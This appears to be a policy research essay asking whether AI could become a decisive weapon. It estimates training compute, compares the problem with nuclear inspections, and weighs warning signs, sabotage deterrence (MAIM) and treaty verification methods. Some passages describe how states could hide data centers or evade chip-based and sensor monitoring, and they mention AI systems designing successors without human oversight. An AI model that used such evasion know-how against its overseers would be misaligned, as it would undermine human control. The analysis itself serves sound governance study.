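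Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but that states could accept inspectors because the technology has few uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear secrets, but those inspectors would have learned little about the West German army. By contrast, an inspector with full access to a large commercial data center could see customers' data, a company's most valuable models and perhaps military software.

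The uranium comparison would work better if states separated the uses of AI. A campus that only trained large models, with no customers and no other military work, would have fewer unrelated secrets to expose. Developers currently have good commercial reasons to mix these uses, because sharing chips between training, research and customers keeps expensive equipment busy.

### Knowing the use without knowing the technology

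Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about identifying how a technology is being used when people broadly understand its effects. Everyone in the missile talks knew what a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile would do, but it was difficult to find out where the missiles were and which rockets were missiles. With AI, an observer could identify every user and every program and still not know whether the next model would give its owner a lasting advantage.

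Military use is therefore weak evidence of the weapon-like regime. In the general-purpose regime, armies would use AI for maintenance, logistics, translation and intelligence, just as they use electricity, so an army renting half of a data center would fit that regime well. A decisive capability could also come from civilian work, as in Pruet and colleagues' scenario of a research tool that makes submarines easier to find.

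Vaynman and Volpe treat uncertainty about AI's effects as a separate and perhaps temporary obstacle to agreement. They expect military and civilian use to remain hard to tell apart even after people understand what AI can do. For anyone trying to work out which regime we are in, uncertainty about effects is the main problem. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and compare the result with what a bomb requires. There is no agreed threshold at which an AI model becomes a decisive weapon, and any threshold would also depend on how well rivals could defend themselves.

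For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit behavior instead of capabilities, for example by banning certain attacks rather than the tools used to carry them out. Attacks are often easier to observe than software. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for most cyberattacks, but in the weapon-like regime the first attack could decide the contest.

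## Could decisive AI arrive without a visible buildout?

If the first attack could decide the contest, a government needs to know how easily it could miss the system behind that attack. A developer might train the system in existing data centers, or a state might build an undeclared site. The system might also need so little compute that nobody would think to look for it.

### A training run inside an existing fleet

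The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 30 percent of that peak is within the range that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for the early stages of training. At that rate, each H100e performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

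*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 19.3 million chip-days*

A run the size of Grok 4 would therefore occupy about 193,000 H100e for 100 days. The table compares this with several sites and fleets, and with a run five times as large. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so someone may already have completed a run of the larger size without disclosing it.

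| Site or fleet | Compute (H100e) | Share needed for 100 days, Grok 4's size | Share needed for 100 days, five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 238% | 1,191% |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | 818,000 | 24% | 118% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 17% | 87% |
| Anthropic's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 16% | 81% |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 11% | 55% |
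| All chips Google owned, end of 2025 | about 5 million | 4% | 19% |

The percentages also give how long the run would take if every chip worked on it. OpenAI's whole fleet could have trained a model the size of Grok 4 in about 11 days, while Horinger would need about eight months.

These figures depend heavily on how busy the chips are. Reinforcement learning keeps them less busy than other training does. If a whole run reached only 5 percent of peak performance, OpenAI's fleet would have needed 66 days to finish it. At half of peak performance and with 8-bit arithmetic, the fleet would have needed just over three days.

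### Would anyone notice?

OpenAI could easily have fit a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's into its fleet. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, an average gain of about 113,000 a month. The run would have used less than two months' worth of that growth.

OpenAI also divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research. If half the fleet was available for research, the run would have taken about 22 percent of that half, and customers might not have noticed a slowdown. Final training runs accounted for only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu find that the share was also small at two Chinese companies, Z.ai (12 percent) and MiniMax (23 percent). A company could make room for an undisclosed run by cutting some of the experiments that account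 for the rest, without building anything new.

A training run of a given size also stands out less as data centers grow. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest site could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

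Companies other than the best-known model developers also have enough chips. One estimate is that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 (You). Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used less than half of Google's chips. The rest served cloud customers or ran services such as recommendation systems. Google could move many of those chips to DeepMind, though cloud customers would probably complain if it broke their contracts.

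If a company trained a decisive AI on computing capacity it already had, a warning system based on new construction would miss it. But companies took years to build that capacity, and outsiders watched them do it. Analysts can therefore still use compute estimates to identify the few organizations able to do a very large training run, but not to tell when one of them starts.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

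A state without a large fleet of commercial data centers, or one that didn't trust its companies to keep a secret, might build its own undeclared site. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

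Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. In North Korea, Iran and Syria, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. The tip about Syria's secret reactor came after Israel had bombed it.

After Iraq, governments gave inspectors more access to undeclared places. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version of the system, but some failures may have gone undiscovered. The history suggests that analysts with public satellite images would be less likely to find a secret data center than an intelligence agency with informants, intercepted messages and better cameras.

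### How small a site could governments detect?

A secret data center would still need electricity and chips, and it would give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers how a government could use each of these to detect one in another state without that state's permission. Thermal satellites could pick up the heat. Customs records may show more chips entering a region than its declared data centers could use, and banks can flag unusual payments to chip suppliers.

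A government that knows how much electricity reaches a building can estimate how many operations the chips inside perform. Economists have similarly checked China's reported growth against its energy use. But Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements may reveal only large violations. Even an accurate reading wouldn't distinguish a data center from an aluminum smelter with the same demand, so someone would have to inspect the building.

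Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They think this is too little power to reveal the site. About 500 data centers worldwide already had capacities above 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate, and most data-center electricity goes to ordinary computing.

Scher later helped write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that relies on detecting such sites. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated total. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored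 facility.

The draft treaty rates how useful different methods would be for checking another country's declarations. The table combines three of these ratings with the power that H100s would need and the time that a training run the size of Grok 4's would take. The power numbers use Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s.

| Size of site (H100e) | Power needed | Time for a run of Grok 4's size | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Supplier records |
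|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 6 months | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 5 years | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 53 years | Somewhat useful | No use | Very useful |

If these ratings are right, a site small enough to escape detection by satellite would be far too small to train a model like Grok 4 in a useful amount of time. But the ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested them against a state that was hiding a data center. They also assume a treaty under which governments share records and allow inspections. Without a treaty, a rival would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever suppliers told it.

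Epoch AI's public database has a much higher threshold, about 100 MW in the United States and somewhat less abroad, so it could omit a hidden 50 MW site that an intelligence agency could easily detect.

A secret project would probably also need compute for experiments. If its final training run accounted for 10 to 23 percent of its research compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would need about four to ten times as much compute as the final run. A site with 100,000 H100e would take two and a half to five and a half years to supply that much. The state could shorten this by copying published methods or running experiments in ordinary commercial data centers.

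A state could still conceal a buildout by dividing the work among several sites, but more sites mean more employees and purchases. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for finding sites of every size they want to monitor, and note that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would probably involve many people.

### Missing chips and missing sites

Of the three methods in the table, Scher and colleagues rate only supplier records as very useful at every size. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories are necessary to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government program would probably have bought its chips through a channel that investigators could trace at some point.

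The chips smuggled into China weaken this argument. If one organization had controlled all of the estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents, it could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 29 days, and analysts don't know where most of the chips are. A gap in the records is therefore a reason to look for a hidden site, but it gives little indication of where that site might be.

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining detection methods, because one may catch what another misses. If satellites, supplier records and informants each had a 50 percent chance of revealing a secret data center, and their failures were independent, the site would have a 12.5 percent chance of staying hidden. But a state hiding a data center would try to defeat all three methods, so the real chance would probably be higher.

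### Small models with military uses

In *The LLM Mirage*, the Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie dispute that training compute measures military risk. They think American policy relies on it because chips are easy to count. A 2023 executive order, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models that might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The order was meant to prevent harm, but its threshold measured only the computing used to train a model.

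Ukrainian forces reportedly use models with millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 data-center chip. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

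Gupta and Reddie also point to Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, strong Chinese language models trained on chips that complied with American export rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total and well below the threshold in the executive order. About 1,500 H100e could do that in 100 days, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in about two hours.

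These are good reasons not to use compute as a general measure of military risk, but they are weaker evidence that a decisive system could arrive unnoticed. Gupta and Reddie define weaponization broadly, to include AI that someone intentionally uses to cause harm, AI that could immediately cause harm, and AI that gives a decisive advantage in a conflict. A model that recognizes a destroyer's radar fits the definition if it helps a missile hit one ship, but its owner wouldn't necessarily gain a lasting advantage over every rival. If such models are cheap to make, other armed forces can make them too, which is closer to the general-purpose regime.

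The developers of the Chinese language models were also followers, who could learn from models that others had already trained with more compute. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments because it knows from published research, or from studying its competitors' models, what is likely to work. Their figures only partly support this, since MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. If followers do save compute this way, the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 shows what a country needs to catch up, which may be less than it would have needed to get there first.

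### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 in 2024, and matching Grok 4 four years after its release would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, not much more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

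Chips also become more efficient, performing about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 230 MW for 100 days with H100s. After two years of both trends, training an equally capable model would need about 10 MW, less than any site in the table where power monitoring is useful.

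If algorithms improved twofold a year, the computing power required would fall by a factor of 16 in four years; if they improved fivefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 625. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress, since the work is mostly ordinary research and engineering. A detection threshold that is adequate today could then become obsolete while governments were still negotiating it.

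Better algorithms help large developers too. If everyone learns of an improvement, the developer with the most chips can use it to train a more capable model and stay ahead. A small project could get ahead only by keeping a major improvement to itself. That is possible, but companies use large amounts of compute to find such improvements. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them running many experiments to learn which training methods work best. A project with little compute would have fewer chances to make such a discovery.

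However, a decisive capability might require a fixed level of performance, such as being good enough to find submarines. Falling costs would then eventually allow a small project to develop it. The largest developers should get there sooner, unless they aren't looking for it.

### Have the largest compute users stayed ahead?

Developers with a lot of compute have built the leading models so far, which is the best reply to the argument that decisive AI may need little compute. The 2026 evidence only partly supports this reply. Epoch AI estimates that five developers each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, while everyone in China together owned about 1.9 million. Open models such as DeepSeek's were, in You's view, not far behind the leaders, but no developer with a small fleet of chips had clearly overtaken them.

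Within the group of five, compute was a poor guide to who was ahead. DeepMind probably had more than Anthropic (1.58 million H100e versus 1.19 million), although the ranges overlap. Yet in May 2026 You thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding tasks that a model does largely on its own. Meta's AI laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up. xAI had the smallest fleet of the five but did the largest known training run. Even so, according to Transformer, evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

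Compute and good models are also linked partly because good models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, for example, allowed it to rent more chips. Outside estimates can exaggerate the link. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to show that compute predicts scores would be circular.

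The evidence suggests that the next leading general model will come from an organization with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it doesn't rule out an unexpected advance by the organization with the fifth-largest chip fleet.

### Running the system takes compute too

Even a system that took little compute to train might need a lot of hardware to have a decisive effect. If each of the 10,000 artificial researchers in an intelligence recursion ran on ten H100s, together they would draw about 120 MW, enough that satellites would be very useful for finding the site. A small secret laboratory could therefore train the system but have trouble running thousands of copies unnoticed, though a large developer could run them on chips it already had.

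A narrower system might not need thousands of copies. If a model could pick out submarines in sensor data, its owner might run it on a few chips, and neither training nor using it would require a conspicuous data center. But the owner would still need sensors in the water, ships or aircraft to maintain them, and weapons that could reach the submarines. Rivals watching for that kind of decisive AI would do better to look for the sensors than the chips.

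## Which compute observations would change the odds?

A cloud company and a state seeking dominance might build the same data centers, but they would probably run them differently, and the best case for compute indicators rests on this difference. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the owner of a data center makes money by selling to as many customers as possible. An owner who gives up those sales must expect something more valuable in return. Analysts should therefore look for choices that would lose a lot of money if AI were a general-purpose technology.

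### Turning paying customers away

If a developer had a system that could do AI research on its own, and that research could lead to a lasting monopoly, each chip would be worth more doing research than answering customers' questions. The developer would raise prices, limit use or stop selling its best model, even while customers wanted more. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a developer that did this for long would lose its customers to a competitor.

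But a company short of chips might also ration customers for a few months to finish a model it plans to sell, or withhold a model because criminals could misuse it. Companies already keep their best models from the public, as Mahmood points out, so restricted access alone is weak evidence.

Analysts would need to set a stricter test in advance. They could look for a six-month period in which a developer used less compute for customers while its total compute grew and it released no new product. Anthropic wouldn't meet this test because its spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled in a year, from about $1 billion to $2.4 billion per half-year, even though it fell as a share of total compute costs.

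### A government takes the keys

A government convinced that one laboratory was close to building a decisive weapon would want to control who could use its chips and copy its models. It might put officials in charge, cut off outside customers and post soldiers at the laboratory's sites. If AI were a general-purpose technology, the government would usually gain more by letting the company sell to everyone and buying what the armed forces needed. Even then, it might take over a site during a war, after a serious security breach, or to rescue a bankrupt company.

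Nobody reported a government takeover of AI companies' data centers in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon's contracts with four developers left the companies in charge of their data centers. Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a government could buy highly strategic capabilities from companies that remained independent, so the absence of a takeover is only mild reassurance.

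Rivals might also see state control where there is none. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any human. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Refusing chips to friends

If the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI wins permanently, even an ally with enough chips could win, and secrets can also leak from its laboratories. The country that controls the chips should then keep them at home. If AI is instead a general-purpose technology, that country would rather sell chips to its allies, both for the revenue and to keep them dependent on its technology.

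The United States came closest to a general cutoff in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced limits on advanced chip exports to most of the world. The limits covered some allies, such as Poland, but exempted 18 close partners. An important aim was to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and a government could want that whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and later allowed H200 sales to China. A government that expected AI to be a decisive weapon soon would probably not have done that.

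### Digging in

An owner who expected a rival to attack might build a data center underground, far from cities, with its own power supply and air defenses. This would be expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. A state that did it anyway would be paying for protection that a cloud company doesn't normally need.

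However, armed forces that rely on AI for ordinary work also need to protect it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers that train and run military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and adds that attackers might target civilian research and industry too. A remote site without fortifications is even weaker evidence, since developers also choose places like Ulanqab for cheap wind power. No fortified AI campus on the scale of Colossus 2 is publicly known.

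### A crowded market

If AI is a general-purpose technology, several suppliers should sell similar capabilities, and competition should push prices down. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The American lead over China also looked small in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimated that if American companies stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

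This evidence is limited because the market could look the same shortly before one developer pulled away. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to let a country leap ahead even if its rivals had been only months behind. Falling prices also reflect only the systems that companies choose to sell. If developers keep their best systems for themselves, last year's capability can get cheaper while one developer gains a monopoly on the most advanced systems.

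### How far each observation moves the estimate

The probabilities in the table are invented. The last column starts from a 20 percent chance of the weapon-like regime.

| Observation | When outsiders might see it | Probability if weapon-like (illustrative) | Probability if general-purpose (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio (illustrative) | Revised chance of weapon-like regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
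| State takes custody of commercial sites | Late, once a government is convinced | 10% | 2% | 5 | 56% |
| Developers move compute away from paying customers | During the decisive work, or months afterward | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| Chip exports cut off to allies and rivals | Possibly years ahead | 15% | 6% | 2.5 | 38% |
| Hardened or isolated sites at large scale | During construction, a year or more ahead | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
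| Many suppliers, equivalent capability, falling prices | Already, but it could end suddenly | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 9% |

Each of the five observations would move the estimate much further than the buildout did, which raised it by less than two points. But the estimates in the first four rows hold only if companies and governments know which regime they are in. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 25 percent for state custody, 24 percent for moving compute away from customers, 23 percent for an export cutoff and 22 percent for hardened sites.

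Developers see their own unreleased results. If that makes them right 90 percent of the time, their moving compute away from customers still raises the estimate to 42 percent. A developer's use of its own chips is therefore a better clue than a government's decisions about those chips, unless the government has seen the developer's results.

Buyers can test the models themselves, so competition among suppliers depends less on beliefs about the future than on how close the decisive step is. If that step is years away, a crowded market might have a 70 percent chance of appearing even in the weapon-like regime. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.93 instead of 0.4, and the estimate would fall only to 19 percent.

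The observations can also share a cause. A government that took over a laboratory would probably also stop it from serving customers and fortify its buildings. An analyst who saw all three and multiplied their likelihood ratios would get a combined ratio of 40 and a probability of 91 percent, which would overstate the evidence if one decision caused all three.

### Do the best signs come too late?

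Of the four signs of the weapon-like regime, the most diagnostic tend to come last. Taking over a company or abandoning its customers is so costly that hardly anyone would do either before being convinced that AI is a decisive weapon. Fortified sites give earlier warning because they take a long time to build, but cautious owners might build them in either regime.

A late sign is useful only if an intelligence recursion lasts long enough for rivals to respond. Suppose a developer moves its chips away from customers on January 1 and the change first appears in its quarterly results in early May. Rivals would have about eight months to respond if the recursion took a year to produce a decisive system, but a six-week recursion would be over before the results came out. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, while their critic David Abecassis suggests it could take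 days to weeks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

Price rises and usage limits would appear sooner than financial accounts, but a growing developer could expand internal research without either. If its fleet grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, it could keep the amount of compute serving customers constant, so that none lost service, and give every new chip to internal research. After nine months, it would have about a million H100 equivalents for that work.

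A government could hide its control of a company by leaving the managers in place and directing their work through classified contracts. An export cutoff would be much harder to hide, since foreign buyers would notice that their chips hadn't arrived. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that a state close to superintelligence would spread false information understating its progress, because rivals who thought it was behind would have less reason to sabotage it.

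Under Patell and Guest's analysis of costly signals, normal behavior may not be reassuring. A signal separates peaceful states from aggressive ones only if an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating it. But if AI could give its owner permanent dominance, an aggressive state would be willing to serve customers and sell chips to allies for a few more years while it waited. A state's leaders might also sincerely intend peace today and change their minds once dominance was within reach.

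Faking progress is less attractive. A country could fortify an empty campus to look stronger, but this would cost a lot and might invite an attack.

### What inspectors and chips could add

Outside observers have to guess how a developer uses its chips, but inspections would let them check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six methods for overseeing work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

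| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs new equipment and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs new sensors and trusted computers |
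| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations privately | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | In use already |

A developer would declare every job its data center had run. Inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted to check that the results matched. They would then add up the computing the declared jobs needed and compare it with the total estimated from, for example, power meter readings. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80 percent of that total, the developer would have to explain the other 20 percent.

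A check like this could reveal that a developer was running something else while claiming to serve customers. It would work only at known sites, so finding hidden data centers would require a separate search. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six methods because the images are less robust.

Inspections could also show how capability changes as a developer uses more compute, which construction records cannot. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to confirm the results of tests on a model without seeing the model, and a series of confirmed tests would track that change. The two regimes differ in how capability responds to compute, so a sudden jump in research ability would be much stronger evidence than a new campus.

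These methods aren't ready for rivals who distrust each other. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based methods, network taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem is how to scan a finished chip and prove that it matches its published design, with no hidden circuits. Methods that rely on people are available sooner, but whistleblowers help only if enough employees know about a violation and are willing to report it. The paper is an early draft that had not been formally peer reviewed.

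### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to monopolize superintelligence would disrupt the project, beginning with covert sabotage and escalating to missile strikes if necessary. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM would have states act before the rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the rival needn't know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing it is itself a deterrent.

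Visible compute helps a state choose targets, but Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line concerns how the compute is used. They would consider sabotage clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. Going by the earlier figures for Anthropic, 10,000 artificial researchers might fit into a small part of a large developer's existing compute, so a rival probably couldn't tell from outside that a developer was crossing this line.

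Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state needs to be certain about the regime, since it can't stake its survival on the hope that automated research will come to little. That is reasonable, but a state would still need a fairly good estimate. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping a decisive project, and a rival's monopoly would be ten times as harmful as the war the strike might cause. If *p* is the probability of the weapon-like regime, striking makes sense only when:

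*p × 0.5 × 10 > 1*

This means striking when *p* is above 20 percent, and the observer in the table starts at exactly 20 percent. Any of the four warning signs would tip the decision toward war, even if the people behind it were right only 60 percent of the time. A government could threaten sabotage at a lower probability, because a threat has smaller downsides than a strike, but the threat would work only if rivals believed the government would follow through.

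In a scenario from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling chips and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. They activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates. The opposite mistake is to count chips carefully but miss a new algorithm. AI Frontiers recommends also monitoring algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy, though much of this is harder to observe than a data center.

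Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence requires red lines that states can monitor, as well as the ability and will to carry out the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises related doubts.

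Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also think red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid failed, and a vague threat is harder to apply to an event that only the offender can see.

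Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state threatened with sabotage gains little by giving in, because stopping its project is about as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project by forcing the state to spend money on protection. They would see ample confirmation of hostile intentions if the state hardened its sites after repeated warnings and refused all transparency.

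Threatening data centers makes their protection a less reliable warning sign. Mueller's essay in Kreps and colleagues lists hardening and concealment among the ordinary ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient whatever course the technology takes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit to specific responses to attacks on AI infrastructure.

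Suppose open threats of sabotage raise the chance of hardened sites to 60 percent in the weapon-like regime and 50 percent in the general-purpose one. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.2, so seeing such sites raises the estimated probability of the weapon-like regime to 23 percent instead of 33. States could learn less from a fortified data center the longer they practiced MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that such deterrence will be temporary anyway, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier.

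### Negotiated limits on compute

A limit on training compute can work without anyone knowing whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology, because inspectors only have to measure how much computing a training run uses, not what the resulting model does. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. Their main fear is that people will lose control of superintelligence, which would be a reason for limits even if no country could use it to dominate the others.

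Whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology still affects what the world would lose by limiting it. If AI is a general-purpose technology and control isn't a serious problem, a limit would sacrifice useful medicines and productivity for little benefit. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice beneficial capabilities and America's technological lead.

Beliefs about the regime also affect who would sign. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. Both might want this protection against surprise if neither expected a small lead to last. A leading country that expected a decisive advantage would have no incentive to take part, though it might still join if it feared losing control of its own system, since winning the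 race wouldn't protect it from that. An agreement might therefore be easiest to reach when a decisive weapon seemed least likely.

Even willing states would struggle to agree on inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

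Daley thinks AI could make this conflict worse. Records of chip use might reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its compute in a crisis, so the country would release as little as possible. Opponents of the agreement would then point to the gaps and demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same records.

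He proposes equipment that separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what was collected. He considers it still conjecture whether this could work against a determined state. Monitors would also have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished, because a warning would come too late once a developer had trained and copied the model.

Daley recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods for verifying a nuclear test ban. AI negotiators would have much less time, because more efficient algorithms would steadily weaken any limit they agreed on.
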